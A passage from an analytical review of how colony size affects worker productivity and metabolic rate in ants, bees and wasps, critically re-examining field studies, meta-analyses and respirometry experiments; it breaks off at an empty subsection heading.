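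In Tschinkel's field counts, larger fire ant colonies produced fewer new workers per worker, as described earlier, but larger colonies also make heavier workers. For 89 of his colonies, Jeanne and colleagues record no effect of colony size on the energy content of a colony's daily production per unit of worker mass. Tschinkel dug these colonies up throughout the year, so he did not control for season as an experiment would. Still, the result suggests that larger colonies produce fewer new workers per worker largely because they make heavier ones.

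Laboratory results can be hard to interpret, as the 2024 study *Sexual Offspring Production by Acorn Ant Temnothorax crassispinus Colonies* shows. Researchers collected acorns containing ant colonies near Opole, Poland. They put 48 colonies, each with a single queen, into artificial nests of three different volumes and fed them for three months. To calculate output per worker, they counted each new worker or male as 1 and each future queen as 3.02, because a queen weighs about three times as much as a male, and divided the total by the number of workers at the start.

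| Nest volume | Colonies analysed | Correlation of output per worker with colony size | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 mm³ | 8 | −0.52 | 0.19 |
| 860 mm³ | 16 | −0.44 | 0.089 |
| 1,760 mm³ | 15 | −0.36 | 0.18 |

The researchers reported no correlation and warned that their statistical power was low. All three correlations are negative and similar in size, though, and combining them by the standard method (Fisher's transformation, weighted by the number of colonies) gives about −0.42, with a p-value of about 0.01. The three groups together are moderate evidence that output per worker fell in the larger colonies.

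The decline may still be a result of laboratory conditions. The researchers describe feeding the ants pieces of jelly about three millimetres across and mention no adjustment for colony size. If every colony got the same piece, the larger ones had less food per worker, and their output per worker had to fall. Each colony also had only one queen. Jeanne and colleagues list two field samples of the same species from Germany. Output per worker did not depend on colony size in 45 colonies from one site and rose with size in 93 colonies from another.

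The smallest nests also caused problems. Four colonies never moved in, and another four, with 149 to 188 workers, did not fit and left some workers and brood outside. The researchers excluded all eight. The remaining colonies in that group had at most 126 workers, so the sample lost the large colonies that would have been most informative about the effect of size.

Laboratory conditions can also hide the inefficiency of large colonies. When food arrives next to the nest, a large colony never exhausts its surroundings and its foragers never have to walk further. Laboratory conditions can also remove some benefits of size, because the ants face no predators and a thermostat sets the temperature. A compromise is to house the colony but let its members forage outside. Researchers in India did this with 48 colonies of the wasp *Ropalidia marginata*, and larger founding groups still had less brood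 per female when the first worker emerged, which rationed food does not explain.

Sampling the same ant colonies twice avoids some of these difficulties. Jeanne and colleagues include 246 English colonies of *Leptothorax acervorum* that researchers sampled this way, and they report no effect of the original number of workers on the dry mass of new ants produced per worker. A sample that large would probably have revealed a large effect.

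### Paper wasps that gain little from a tenth member

The best evidence for levelling off comes from *Polistes dominula*, in which a few females start a nest together in spring. *Predictors of nest growth* covers 65 nests in cactus hedges in southern Spain, each with 2 to 12 females. Researchers marked the wasps and counted the cells in each nest twice, about a month apart, to measure output as cells added per day. Among the 17 nests they followed until the first workers matured, those that had grown faster also contained more, and older, brood.

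In their fitted model, a third wasp joining a pair adds 0.11 cells a day, or 23%. An eleventh wasp joining a group of ten adds 0.0074 cells a day, or 0.7%, and a twelfth reduces growth by about 1%. These figures imply that a pair builds about 0.48 cells a day and a group of ten about 1.09. The group of ten has five times as many wasps as the pair but builds 2.3 times as fast, a scaling exponent of about 0.5.

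The near-zero gain at ten is uncertain, because the squared term that produces it has a p-value of 0.098 and only eight of the 65 nests had more than eight wasps. A formula with a negative squared term also always has a peak. A power law with b = 0.5 fits the predicted growth of the pair and the group of ten too, and it gives almost the same gain for a third wasp (22%). For an eleventh, it gives 5%, about seven times the estimate from the researchers' model. The two curves differ by only about 5% for groups of six, while individual nests grew at anything from 0.19 to 1.63 cells a day. The data can show that each added wasp contributes less than the one before, but not whether the contribution reaches zero.

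Whichever curve is right, the reason for the decline may not apply to colonies of sterile workers. A *Polistes dominula* female who helps on another's nest could leave and start her own, or join a smaller group. She may also inherit the nest if the dominant female dies. These prospects give her reasons to work less that a honey bee worker doesn't have. The researchers think the falling gains help explain why groups in this population average only five to seven females.

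### Honey bees at the top of the range

Hives in the same field, with the same flowers and weather, can differ greatly in strength. For *Effect of Honey Bee Colony Strength on Foraging Productivity* (2026), researchers put hives on scales that recorded their weight every five minutes during two almond blooms in California and two tree blooms in Italy. They split each set of hives at the median strength.

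| Bloom | Hives at the start | Weight gain per frame of bees, strong relative to weak |
|---|---|---|
| Almond, 2023 | 24 | 2.63 |
| Almond, 2024 | 16 | 2.19 |
| Robinia, 2025 | 10 | 1.19 |
| Sweet chestnut, 2025 | 10 | 1.3 |

Strong colonies did better per frame in every bloom, and their advantage was much larger in late winter than in summer. The researchers suggest that cold weather explains the seasonal difference, because a weak colony has to use more of its bees to keep warm.

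The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Across all the hives in 2023, strength and gain per frame were weakly related (R² = 0.07). During the Robinia bloom they were almost unrelated (R² = 0.02) until the researchers removed two colonies with young queens, after which R² rose to 0.70. The two Italian studies used the same ten colonies. The researchers also divided by strength at the start, so if strong colonies grew faster during the bloom, the ratio includes work done by later bees but counts only the original ones. Several of the researchers work for BeeHero, which developed the scales.

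In three of the four studies, the strongest hives gained similar amounts, both in total and per frame. The researchers interpret this as the advantage of size running out. But the pattern covers only the top quarter of hives, which is four hives in 2024 and two or three in each Italian study, and hives of similar strength would be expected to gain similar amounts anyway. Earlier studies conflict. Harbo found that the strongest colonies had little advantage per bee over medium ones, while data from Latvia showed no slowing.

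Even if the yield *per bee* really does level off, total output may still not be near a ceiling. C. L. Farrar's honey figures, quoted earlier, are an example. If a colony of 15,000 bees produces 15 units of honey, his ratios give 41.4 units for 30,000 bees, 66.6 for 45,000 and 92.4 for 60,000. Each additional 15,000 bees adds about the same amount (26.4, 25.2 and 25.8 units). The yield per bee flattens only because the low yield of the first 15,000 counts for less and less in the average.

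This pattern would appear if every colony, whatever its size, needed about 6,500 bees to keep the nest warm and tend the brood, and each additional bee gathered the same amount. The yield per bee would then rise quickly at first and level off as the colony grew. Colonies would also need more bees for this work in cold weather, which fits the larger advantage of strong hives during the almond bloom. Farrar's figures don't cover colonies above 60,000 bees, and the constant gain from each added bee in a rich bloom may not continue once the colony has emptied the nearby flowers.

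## Reviews that pool the studies

Most studies of colony size cover one species and a few dozen colonies, and their results disagree. Pooling them lets researchers test whether output per worker generally falls with colony size across ants, bees and wasps. Two teams have done this and reached different conclusions, partly using data on the same ants.

### Ants with very small colonies

Kramer, Scharf and Foitzik (2014), in *The role of per-capita productivity in the evolution of small colony sizes*, analysed 12 data sets on eight species of ants that nest in small cavities. Output per worker fell as colony size increased in six of the eight species, although the researchers had thought such small colonies might never reach the size at which it starts to fall.

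One reason they suggest is that foragers of these species search alone, so each trip should take longer as the colony grows. Another is a shortage of nest sites. In one species, spreading the colony over several nests helped avoid the decline. Kramer and colleagues take this as a sign that food was the limit, but a colony with several nests also has more room, so the limit could have been either food or space.

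Some of the decline in output per worker came from colonies without a queen. Jeanne and colleagues obtained the raw data from Kramer's team, removed the queenless colonies and refitted 11 of the data sets. The slope of log output on log colony size rose in nine of them, and the average rise across all 11 was 0.098. Raising a slope from 0.80 to 0.90, for example, shrinks the estimated loss of output per worker in a colony ten times as large from 37% to 21%. Jeanne and colleagues call the corrected pattern less negative than the original, which still implies some decline.

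Whether it is right to remove those colonies depends on why they had no queen. If large colonies lose their queens more often, the lost output is a real effect of size. But if a collector took only one nest of a colony that occupied several, the queen may have been alive in another.

### Counting rises and falls in 215 data sets

Jeanne and colleagues extended the question to all the social Hymenoptera. They looked through 295 publications that cite Michener and searched Web of Science for work on colony size and productivity. They kept 90 studies, with 215 data sets on 80 species.

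Jeanne and colleagues included a data set only if it covered at least seven colonies at about the same stage and excluded failed colonies. They rejected laboratory set-ups they judged too unnatural, and studies that tracked a single colony as it grew. The pooled result therefore describes differences between colonies, and a colony that gains workers might behave differently.

The table shows how output per worker changed with colony size. The split of the large-colony groups into ants and others follows from Jeanne and colleagues' totals.

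| Group | Data sets | Rises | No effect | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-colony groups | 70 | 12 | 42 | 16 |
| – ants | 45 | 6 | 27 | 12 |
| – honey bees, bumble bees, yellowjackets, swarm-founding wasps | 25 | 6 | 15 | 4 |
| Small-colony groups | 145 | 18 | 71 | 56 |

The small-colony groups are the sweat bees and their allies, the carpenter bees and their allies, and the paper wasps that start nests without a swarm. The labels apply to whole branches of the family tree, so every ant counts as "large-colony", including the species that Kramer's team chose because their colonies are small.

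If size never affected output per worker, testing all 70 data sets from large-colony groups at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two rises and two falls by chance. The table has 12 rises and 16 falls. So output per worker probably does change with size in some species and places, in both directions, unless the trends come from flaws that Jeanne and colleagues missed. They write that they "see no evidence of declining per-capita productivity" in the large-colony insects. That fairly describes the average, but it is too strong for the ants, where falls outnumber rises by two to one.

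The counts are also less solid than the total of 215 data sets suggests, because one paper can supply many entries. Seven of the "no effect" entries come from a single paper on the Australian bee *Amphylaeus morosus*, whose nests hold one or two females, and two of those seven use the same 134 nests. Another eight entries come from one study of the sweat bee *Halictus ligatus* in New York, which counted both offspring and cells in four samples of nests. Six of the eight are falls, and nobody ran a statistical test on any of them.

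Jeanne and colleagues reanalysed data on 12 of Rangel and Seeley's honey bee swarms and found that only two of six measures per bee changed significantly with swarm size. Those two measures, the area of comb built for workers and the area built for males, changed in opposite directions.

### Averaging the slopes

A count also gives a sample of nine nests the same weight as a sample of 200. Jeanne and colleagues therefore ran two meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones.

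The larger review uses the scaling exponent b from each data set. This is the slope of log output on log colony size, and a value of 1 means that output per worker doesn't change with colony size. Slopes from the same study, the same species or closely related species are likely to be similar. The model allows for that, so seven results on one bee species no longer count as seven independent tests.

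The analysis covers 109 slopes from 49 species. The overall average slope is 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval that includes 1. For the large-colony groups (66 data sets), the average is 0.99 and the interval runs from 0.89 to 1.10. The table shows the output per worker that these exponents imply.

| Exponent | Colony twice as large | Ten times as large | A hundred times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
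| 0.89 (bottom of interval) | −7% | −22% | −40% |
| 0.95 (average, all groups) | −3% | −11% | −21% |
| 0.99 (average, large-colony groups) | −1% | −2% | −4% |
| 1.10 (top of interval) | +7% | +26% | +58% |

So the data are consistent with anything from 22% less to 26% more output per worker when colony size rises tenfold. They rule out a steep average decline, such as the earlier example of a 0.75 exponent, which is well below the interval for the large-colony groups. The figures in the last column are less reliable because they assume that one exponent holds over a hundredfold range.

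The interval of 0.89 to 1.10 is for the average slope, and single species can lie well outside it. Jeanne and colleagues found that, for most groups, sampling error did not explain a large share of the variation between slopes. They attribute this share to real differences between species, populations and food supplies, and to differences in how researchers measured output and controlled for season and stage. The average is therefore little help in predicting the effect of size in a particular species.

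Most of the individual slopes have intervals that include 1, but many of those intervals are wide. For example, among the colonies of the swarming wasp *Polybia occidentalis* that Jeanne and Nordheim reset to the founding stage, a typical colony of 278 females produced 10.4 milligrams of brood per founding female, and a typical colony of 719 produced 19.4 milligrams. Those two figures alone imply an exponent of about 1.66. Yet the meta-analysis treats the two years of that study separately, and the interval for each year includes 1. In such a small sample, an interval that includes 1 doesn't rule out a large rise or fall in output per female.

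The average for the large-colony groups also mixes different kinds of output. Slopes were significantly higher for stored food than for counts of offspring. Studies that measured only part of a colony's output had slopes about 0.20 lower than studies that measured all of it, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.14). If it is real, partial measures overstate the loss in large colonies. Jeanne and colleagues got the same overall result when they reran the analysis with only the complete measures, and again with only brood weight.

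Random errors in counting workers also bias the slopes, making the fitted line flatter than the true one. If such errors make up 5% of the variation in recorded colony size (on the log scale), a true slope of 1 will appear as 0.95, the same as the overall average. Differences between colonies in queens and sites bias the slopes upward, as the bumble bee results showed, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

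The meta-analysis also uses a single slope for each data set, so it cannot show a bend in the relationship. *Effect of Honey Bee Colony Strength on Foraging Productivity* reports levelling off only among the strongest hives, which a straight line through all the hives would miss. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence about whether output per worker falls steadily with colony size, but poor evidence about whether it flattens near the top of a species' size range.

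### Lone females against groups

Many small-colony bees and wasps nest alone or in groups of two or three, so their colony sizes vary too little to fit a line. For these, Jeanne and colleagues compared average output per female between single-female nests and nests of two or more. They divided the difference by a measure of the spread between nests so that studies that counted different things could be pooled. If lone females average 5 young, grouped females average 4 each, and the typical spread is 2, the effect is −0.5.

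This meta-analysis covers 54 data sets from 24 species. Overall, females in groups tended to produce less, but the interval for the average effect includes zero. For paper wasps that start nests without a swarm, the interval is entirely below zero. The average for sweat bees was also negative, but not significant. Many data sets for carpenter bees and their relatives showed no effect or a gain from grouping.

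Jeanne and colleagues acknowledge that pooling all groups of two or more loses information. In the sweat bee *Lasioglossum baleicum*, output per female was highest in nests of two. In another sweat bee, *Halictus scabiosae*, one to three helpers had no effect on output per head, and further helpers lowered it. In the pooled average, a rise in output per head from one female to two can cancel a fall from three to six, making size appear not to matter in that species.

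The result also depends on whether nests that contain no brood are counted. Most of these belong to lone females. In bees, ants may have raided these nests, which would make them failed colonies, or the owners may have reared nothing. As an invented example, suppose that four of ten lone females have empty nests and the other six have five young each, while one of ten pairs has an empty nest and the other nine have eight young each. Lone females do better if the empty nests are excluded, with 5.0 young per female against 4.0 in the pairs, but the pairs do better if the empty nests are included, with 3.6 against 3.0.

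Jeanne and colleagues first left out empty nests, a choice that favours Michener's pattern, and then repeated the analysis with them included. The sweat bees' average became less negative and the carpenter bees' average became positive, but both intervals were extremely wide. In some data sets more than half of the nests were empty, so including them or not can matter a great deal, and the data don't show which is right.

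### Where the decline seems real

Paper wasps that start nests without a swarm are the clearest exception. Their output per worker declines as colonies grow, both in the counts and in the two meta-analyses, though in the analysis of slopes the decline is only a trend. It also fits *Predictors of nest growth*, in which each added wasp brought a smaller gain.

As with *Polistes dominula*, this exception may be weak evidence about sterile workers. Jeanne and colleagues argue that founding groups of these wasps are not a valid test of Michener's hypothesis, because the founders compete over who lays the eggs. Di Pietro and colleagues found no decline in output per worker in nests founded by one queen and worked by her daughters. They also cite two studies of other *Polistes* species in which output over the whole season was proportional to worker number. But workers in some paper wasps can breed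 and go on competing after the founding stage, so competition may reduce output per worker in large nests too.

The evidence for a decline is weaker in sweat bees. In 99 nests of *Lasioglossum aeneiventre* from Costa Rica, with up to 14 females each, output per female rose with group size. One of the declines Michener reported came from 109 nests of *Lasioglossum imitatum*, but a sample of 28 founding nests from Kansas showed no effect of group size. This supports the suspicion that differences in colony stage produced at least part of the decline in the larger sample, though 28 nests could be too few to detect a moderate decline.

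Jeanne and colleagues also compared the 86 counted data sets on small-colony bees and found significantly more falls among the sweat bees and their allies than among the carpenter bees and their allies (p = 0.021). But their test treats all 86 as independent, and 15 are the repeated entries on *Amphylaeus morosus* and *Halictus ligatus* described above, so the true p-value is probably higher. The two groups did not differ significantly in the meta-analysis, which allows for repeated entries but covers fewer data sets.

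### How much the choices matter

Jeanne and colleagues weighed brood instead of counting it and removed queenless colonies, and both choices raise the slopes. They also left out failed colonies and empty nests, which probably lowers the slopes. Each choice is defensible, but the effects are not small. Removing queenless colonies from Kramer's ants moved the slopes by about 0.1, as much as the distance from the average for the large-colony groups to either end of its interval.

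Jeanne and colleagues are also inconsistent about failed colonies. In discussing how to measure efficiency, they write that failure is unlikely to be independent of output per worker, but in their rules for including studies, they call it plausible that efficiency plays little or no role. If small or inefficient colonies do die more often, the bias favours Michener, as described earlier, so it doesn't undermine the finding of little or no average decline. Large colonies could then be slightly better than the averages suggest.

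All six data sets on swarm-founding wasps come from three investigations of two species, and members of the team that wrote the 2022 review carried out all three. The studies' design is among the best available, but no independent team has repeated it.

Few of the researchers who collected the 215 data sets were trying to measure output per worker. This probably reduces publication bias, because someone who counted workers for another purpose had little reason to withhold a result that showed no trend. However, many of them recorded only one kind of output. For this reason, Jeanne and colleagues conclude that Michener's hypothesis is in serious doubt for many species, but do not claim to have refuted it. They conclude that a full test needs new studies designed to measure all of a colony's input and output.

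### Responses since 2022

Later researchers have mostly accepted the result. *Sexual Offspring Production by Acorn Ant Temnothorax crassispinus Colonies*, which studies one of the species in Kramer's data, cites it as evidence against a decline in output per worker. Di Pietro and colleagues give the most substantial response. They agree that output per worker is usually constant, but argue that much of the dispute arises because some researchers measure the rate at which a colony rears brood at one moment and others measure what it has produced by the end of its life.

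One of their points is that the founding queen could rear some young without help. If every female in a small nest, including the queen, can rear three young, a nest with one worker has six young and a nest with ten workers has 33. Counting only the workers gives 6.0 and 3.3 young per worker, and a slope of 0.74, although every female is equally productive. Counting the queen as well gives 3.0 young per female in both nests. The error is negligible in a honey bee colony but large in the small colonies where Michener's pattern has survived best.

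Di Pietro and colleagues then reanalysed the published data on *Halictus scabiosae*, the sweat bee in which more than three helpers had lowered output per head. They included nests that failed and tried counting the foundress as a helper. With both changes, returns per head were constant or rising, because helpers also protect the nest. This measure combines survival with efficiency, so it is better for judging whether helping is worthwhile but worse for judging how well a group of a given size works.

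Di Pietro and colleagues also assumed constant output per worker in their model of how social life evolved, citing their own 12 colonies and the 2022 meta-analysis. Constant output fits the average across species well, but species differ widely.

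## Measurements of colony metabolism

Brood counts measure what a colony produces, but efficiency also depends on its metabolic rate, the energy its members use per hour. In most of the ants studied, larger colonies use less energy per gram. Yet the pooled reviews found that, within a species, output per worker hardly changes with colony size on average. Either larger colonies turn food into young more efficiently, or the two kinds of measurement describe different things.

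### How to measure a colony's breathing

Animals burn food with oxygen and give off carbon dioxide, so a biologist can estimate their energy use from how much carbon dioxide they produce. In flow-through respirometry, air passes through a sealed chamber at a known rate, and an infrared analyser measures the carbon dioxide in the air that comes out. As a hypothetical example, if 500 millilitres of air free of carbon dioxide flows over a colony each minute and leaves with 100 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the colony is producing 0.05 millilitres of the gas a minute, or 3 millilitres an hour.

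Mason, Kwapich and Tschinkel (2015), in *Respiration, worker body size, tempo and activity in whole colonies of ants*, used this method on 15 species, nearly all from around Tallahassee, Florida. They fed each colony 24 hours before measuring it, gave it 12 hours to settle in the chamber and held it at 30°C. A cheaper method is to seal the ants in and measure the carbon dioxide as it builds up. Ko, Komilian and colleagues (2022), in *Metabolic scaling of fire ants (Solenopsis invicta) engaged in collective behaviors*, did this with a 250-millilitre chamber and ignored the first 15 minutes, while the ants calmed down.

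Both methods give one figure for everything in the chamber, so the mix of adults and brood affects the result. Mason and colleagues cite rates of 430 microlitres of oxygen per gram per hour for workers, 220 for pupae and 190 for larvae. With equal weights of larvae and pupae, a colony that is one fifth brood by weight would use 385, and one that is half brood would use 318, about 18% less, even if the ants behaved the same way. Mason and colleagues therefore removed workers or brood until most colonies had about four parts workers to one part brood.

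Combining studies done at different temperatures can introduce errors. The usual correction assumes that metabolic rate doubles with every 10°C rise, but in Ko's fire ants it rose only 1.45-fold. For ants like these, correcting a measurement from 30°C to 25°C this way gives a rate about 15% too low. Such errors mostly add scatter. They would bias the exponent only if researchers tended to measure large colonies at one temperature and small ones at another.

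### Why b = 1 is the natural guess for a colony

Larger animals use less energy per gram than smaller ones. Max Kleiber showed in the early 1930s that the resting metabolic rate of mammals and birds rises as roughly the 3/4 power of body mass. A 10-kilogram mammal uses about 12% as much energy per gram as a 10-gram one, based on figures in *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* (Harrison, Biewener and colleagues, 2022). The exponent varies between groups of animals, mostly from 0.5 to 1, and biologists still disagree about the cause.

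Several of the proposed causes involve geometry. If an animal grows without changing shape, its surface area increases only as the 2/3 power of its mass. A large animal therefore has less skin per gram to lose heat through and less gut wall per gram to absorb food through. Other explanations concern the blood vessels, which must carry fuel and oxygen farther in a large body.

None of this applies in an obvious way to ants. A thousand ants are a thousand separate bodies, each with its own surface and its own air tubes, and two thousand similar ants have twice the surface as well as twice the mass. If each worker weighs m and uses energy at a rate r, then N workers weigh Nm and use Nr, so energy use is proportional to mass and b equals 1. Harrison and colleagues add that in the laboratory the food and oxygen available to each ant do not depend on colony size. (Honey bees in winter are an exception,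 because they huddle in a cluster to keep warm and a big cluster has less surface per bee.)

An exponent below 1 in an ant colony must therefore come from which ants are in the colony or from what they do. Researchers can test this directly because a colony, unlike an animal, can be taken apart and measured in pieces.

The measured exponents vary a good deal with what is placed in the chamber. All of those below relate energy use to mass, except the one for *Temnothorax rugatulus*, where the paper's term is "colony size".

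| In the chamber | What differs in size | b |
|---|---|---|
| Whole harvester ant colonies | Colonies of one species | 0.72–0.75 |
| Harvester ant workers picked at random | Groups of workers | About 1 |
| Fire ant workers picked at random | Groups of workers | 0.95–1.04 |
| Whole *Temnothorax rugatulus* colonies | Colonies of one species | 0.78 |
| Colonies of 51 ant species | Species | 0.69–0.89, depending on the kind of species |
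| Colonies of 15 ant species | Species | 1.0 |

### Harvester ants, whole and halved

Much of the best evidence comes from one species, the California seed-harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex californicus*. In *Allometric scaling of metabolism, growth, and activity in whole colonies*, Waters, Holbrook and colleagues (2010) measured the energy use of whole laboratory colonies and found that it did not match an additive model, which sums the energy use of individual members. Waters, Fewell and Harrison (2011) report a measured exponent of 0.75, the same as Kleiber's, in a conference abstract, *Metabolic and behavioral integration in social insect colonies*.

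In his doctoral dissertation, James Waters (2012) took colonies apart and found that the energy use of random collections of workers scaled with b = 1, as the additive model predicts. Ko and colleagues found the same in fire ants. In 68 trials at three temperatures, with groups of 20 to 2,000 workers and no queens or brood, the exponents lay between 0.95 and 1.04. So the saving seems to require a functioning colony. Another reading is that loose workers are agitated. Waters notes that ants removed from their colonies often search continuously for a way back. If nearly every ant in a loose group is searching, few ants rest in groups of any size, so energy use per ant stays the same.

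In the most informative experiment, Waters, Ochs and colleagues changed the size of functioning colonies (*Differentiating causality and correlation in allometric scaling*, 2017). They measured the energy use of 12 colonies of the same age, which had grown to between roughly 40 and 400 workers in a year. Then they removed half of each colony's workers, larvae and pupae and measured it again. With b = 0.75, halving a colony should raise its energy use per gram by 19% (a factor of 2^0.25). *Scaling of ant colony interaction networks* (Toth, Fewell and Waters, 2023) reports that the rise was as large as the power law predicted. It also describes a control for disturbance, in which the researchers took workers out and put them back before the first measurement.

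A better queen can't explain this result, because the same colony had a higher metabolic rate per gram once it was smaller. But each colony stayed in the same nest box, about 25 centimetres square, so halving the number of ants also halved the crowding. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of colony size from that of crowding, which might bias the exponent in either direction. Cao and Dornhaus reported in *Ants under crowded conditions consume more energy* (2008) that crowding raises energy use. If that holds for harvester ants, crowding raised the large colonies' metabolic rates, and the exponent in a roomier nest would be lower still. If crowding instead calms harvester ants, a large colony with more space would lose some of its advantage. Halving the nest's area along with the colony would keep crowding constant and isolate the effect of colony size.

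### Comparing species

Hou, Kaspari and colleagues (2010), in *Energetic basis of colonial living in social insects*, compared colonies with single insects across many species. They treated the total mass of a colony's members as the mass of one body. On that basis, colonies' metabolic rate, growth, reproduction and lifespan changed with mass in almost the same way as those of solitary insects. The researchers took this as evidence that a colony is a superorganism, one organism made of many animals, and that natural selection has acted on whole colonies.

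Pequeno and Glazier (2025), in *Divergent evolution of colony‐level metabolic scaling in ants*, reject a single metabolic scaling exponent for all social insects. They assembled published measurements for 51 ant species, with colonies weighing from 0.0002 to 57 grams. For each species, they recorded its position in the food chain, how closely its foragers coordinate, and whether its workers come in one size or several. Their model allows for relatedness between species and differences between studies.

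| Species group | b (95% interval) | Energy per gram in a colony ten times as heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly plant-feeding | 0.69 (0.58–0.79) | −51% |
| Mostly predatory | 0.81 (0.74–0.89) | −35% |
| Workers of one size | 0.75 (0.68–0.82) | −44% |
| Workers of several sizes | 0.89 (0.79–1.00) | −22% |

The species are divided into plant-feeding and predatory groups only for display. In the model itself, the exponent rises by 0.14 with each step up the food chain, and by another 0.14 if workers come in several sizes. For a species with workers of one size, the exponent is about 0.62 at level 2 (eating mostly plant matter) and 0.90 at level 4 (eating other predators). How closely foragers coordinate had no detectable effect on the exponent.

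Pequeno and Glazier think predators need more energy because prey is harder to find than plant sap, so a large colony must search a larger area. Predatory species did use more energy at a given colony mass, which fits this explanation, but nobody measured the area they search. For most species, the position in the food chain is an average for the genus, because direct estimates existed for only 13 species.

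Some biologists expected species with workers of several sizes to save energy, because each size does the job it suits. Instead, the energy use of these species rose more steeply with colony mass. Pequeno and Glazier suggest that specialists may work at a consistently high rate and bring in enough extra food to more than make up for the energy they use. Colony mass may also explain the result, as they partly acknowledge. Species with workers of several sizes occurred only among colonies heavier than about 0.01 grams. If the exponent rises with colony mass across all ants, these species would show a higher exponent whatever their workers were like.

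Mason and colleagues found no saving. Across their 15 species, whole-colony respiration rose in proportion to colony weight, with an exponent of 1.0, although single workers scaled with 0.76. One weakness is that they broke up colonies of the three species with the largest colonies and counted the fragments as separate replicates. A fragment without a queen may behave more like a loose group of workers, for which b is about 1. But they controlled temperature, feeding, brood and crowding more strictly than most researchers, choosing chambers in which ants covered about half the floor whatever the size of the colony. Fifteen species can't outweigh 51, particularly as Pequeno and Glazier's data include Mason's measurements, but the disagreement suggests that the exponent across species depends on how researchers standardise the colonies.

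Almost all of these measurements come from colonies of no more than a few hundred workers, because larger ones don't fit in the chambers. Some ant species have colonies of hundreds of millions, and the respirometry doesn't show whether the saving continues at that scale.

### Larger workers

Large ants use less energy per gram than small ones, so a colony will have b below 1 if its workers get heavier as it grows. It is easy to calculate how much this can explain. Suppose a worker's metabolic rate rises as the power c of its mass, and average worker mass rises as the power s of the number of workers, N. The colony's mass is then proportional to N^(1+s) and its energy use to N^(1+cs), which gives

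b = (1 + cs)/(1 + s)

Tschinkel found that total worker mass in fire ants rises as the 1.20 power of worker number, so s = 0.20. With Mason's c of 0.76, b is 0.96. *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* reports a much lower c of 0.35 for resting harvester ant workers, which gives a b of 0.89. So heavier workers probably explain a small part of the saving within a species. They matter more across species, where workers differ far more in size. But the formula never gives a value below c, so if c is 0.76, heavier workers alone cannot produce the 0.69 of the plant-feeding ants or the 0.72 to 0.75 of the harvester ant colonies.

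They can't explain the halving experiment either. The researchers removed workers from a colony whose adults were already fully grown, so average worker size stayed about the same unless they happened to remove unusually large or small ones.

### Idle workers

Running ants can use up to six times as much energy as resting ones, so a colony in which more workers rest will use less energy per gram. Waters found that a larger share of workers were inactive in larger harvester ant colonies. It is unclear how general this is. Fewell and Harrison conclude that the share of workers at rest does not generally depend on colony size, though it may in some species. Mason and colleagues cite an older comparison across ant species in which workers in larger colonies were active more of the time.

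Even in harvester ants, activity does not seem to explain the whole difference. Toth and colleagues report that walking speeds before and after the halving did not fully account for the change in metabolic rate.

Porfiri, De Lellis and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse social contagion as a mechanism for regulating mass behaviors*, propose a reason why larger colonies would have more idle ants. They reanalysed sixteen 30-second videos of the same harvester ants, eight of whole colonies and eight of halved ones. They counted an ant as active if it moved more than 3 millimetres during the video, and two ants as interacting when they were within 6 millimetres of each other, about one body length.

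Social contagion is the spread of a behaviour from one individual to its neighbours. In reverse social contagion, an active ant that meets another active ant may stop. The model works as follows:

1. Let E be the number of interactions in a colony of N ants. Each ant then has on average 2E/N neighbours.
2. If A ants are active and ants mix freely, a fraction A/N of those neighbours are active. The number of meetings that could stop an ant is therefore A × (2E/N) × (A/N), or 2EA²/N².
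3. Idle ants also start moving again by themselves, at a rate the model takes to be proportional to N. In a steady state, the two balance, so 2EA²/N² = qN, where q is a constant.
4. Solving for A gives A = √(qN³/2E).

In the videos, E rose as the 1.47 power of N. With that exponent in the last line, the number of active ants rises as N^0.77. By the fitted formula, about 66% of the ants are active in a colony of 50 and about 42% in a colony of 350. The observed numbers of active ants agreed fairly well with this (R² = 0.71).

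Porfiri and colleagues link activity to energy use with a formula that economists use for labour and capital, treating active ants as labour and idle ones as capital. The formula predicts an exponent of 0.80, while their measured exponent is 0.72 (95% interval about 0.59 to 0.85). Oddly, it also implies that a colony without idle ants would use no energy. Adding up the energy used by active and idle ants is more natural. If an active ant uses six times as much energy as an idle one, the fall in activity as colonies grow from 50 to 350 ants gives an exponent of about 0.83. If it uses three times as much, the exponent is about 0.88. Even if idle ants used no energy, the exponent could not go below 0.77. So the model may explain much of the energy saving in these ants, but probably not all of it.

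The model is also sensitive to how fast contacts increase with colony size. The 95% interval for the contact exponent of 1.47 runs from 1.07 to 1.87, which by Porfiri's formula gives a metabolic exponent anywhere from 0.97 to 0.63. The way contacts are counted matters even more. Toth and colleagues used recordings from the same set of colonies but counted antennal touches, and found that contacts per ant did not change with colony size (about 1.2 per ant in 30 seconds). That corresponds to a contact exponent of 1, at which Porfiri and colleagues say their model predicts no energy saving. Yet they also write that antennal contacts gave them similar results to distance. This conflict leaves the model's central assumption in doubt. Since the two teams share members and videos, the difference presumably comes from the counting rules or the samples, which were ten networks in one study and 16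 in the other.

Porfiri and colleagues also found that the average distance an ant walked did not change with colony size (p = 0.915). If fewer ants were active in larger colonies, the active ones must therefore have walked further, which fits Fewell and Harrison's remark that individuals' movement rates vary more in larger colonies. But the unchanged average distance weakens the case that larger colonies save energy by moving less.

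Toth and colleagues suggest that ants in larger colonies are more insulated from one another, so they receive fewer stimuli that rouse them. When colonies were halved, the share of possible pairs of ants that touched rose from 0.02 to 0.05, and this share correlated with energy use per gram. I don't think the correlation adds much support, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of colony size. If each ant has a fixed number of contacts, the share falls automatically as colonies grow. Like anything else that declines with colony size, it will then correlate with energy use per gram, whether or not it has any effect on it.

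The remaining explanation is that larger colonies divide work more finely and so waste less effort. Fewell and Harrison favour it, and add that larger colonies often keep a larger share of workers on maintenance and in reserve, roles that use less energy than foraging and brood care. The steeper exponents of species with several kinds of worker count against a simple version of this explanation, but they don't rule it out within a species, where a growing colony can divide tasks more finely among workers of the same size.

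### Economy or idleness in one small ant

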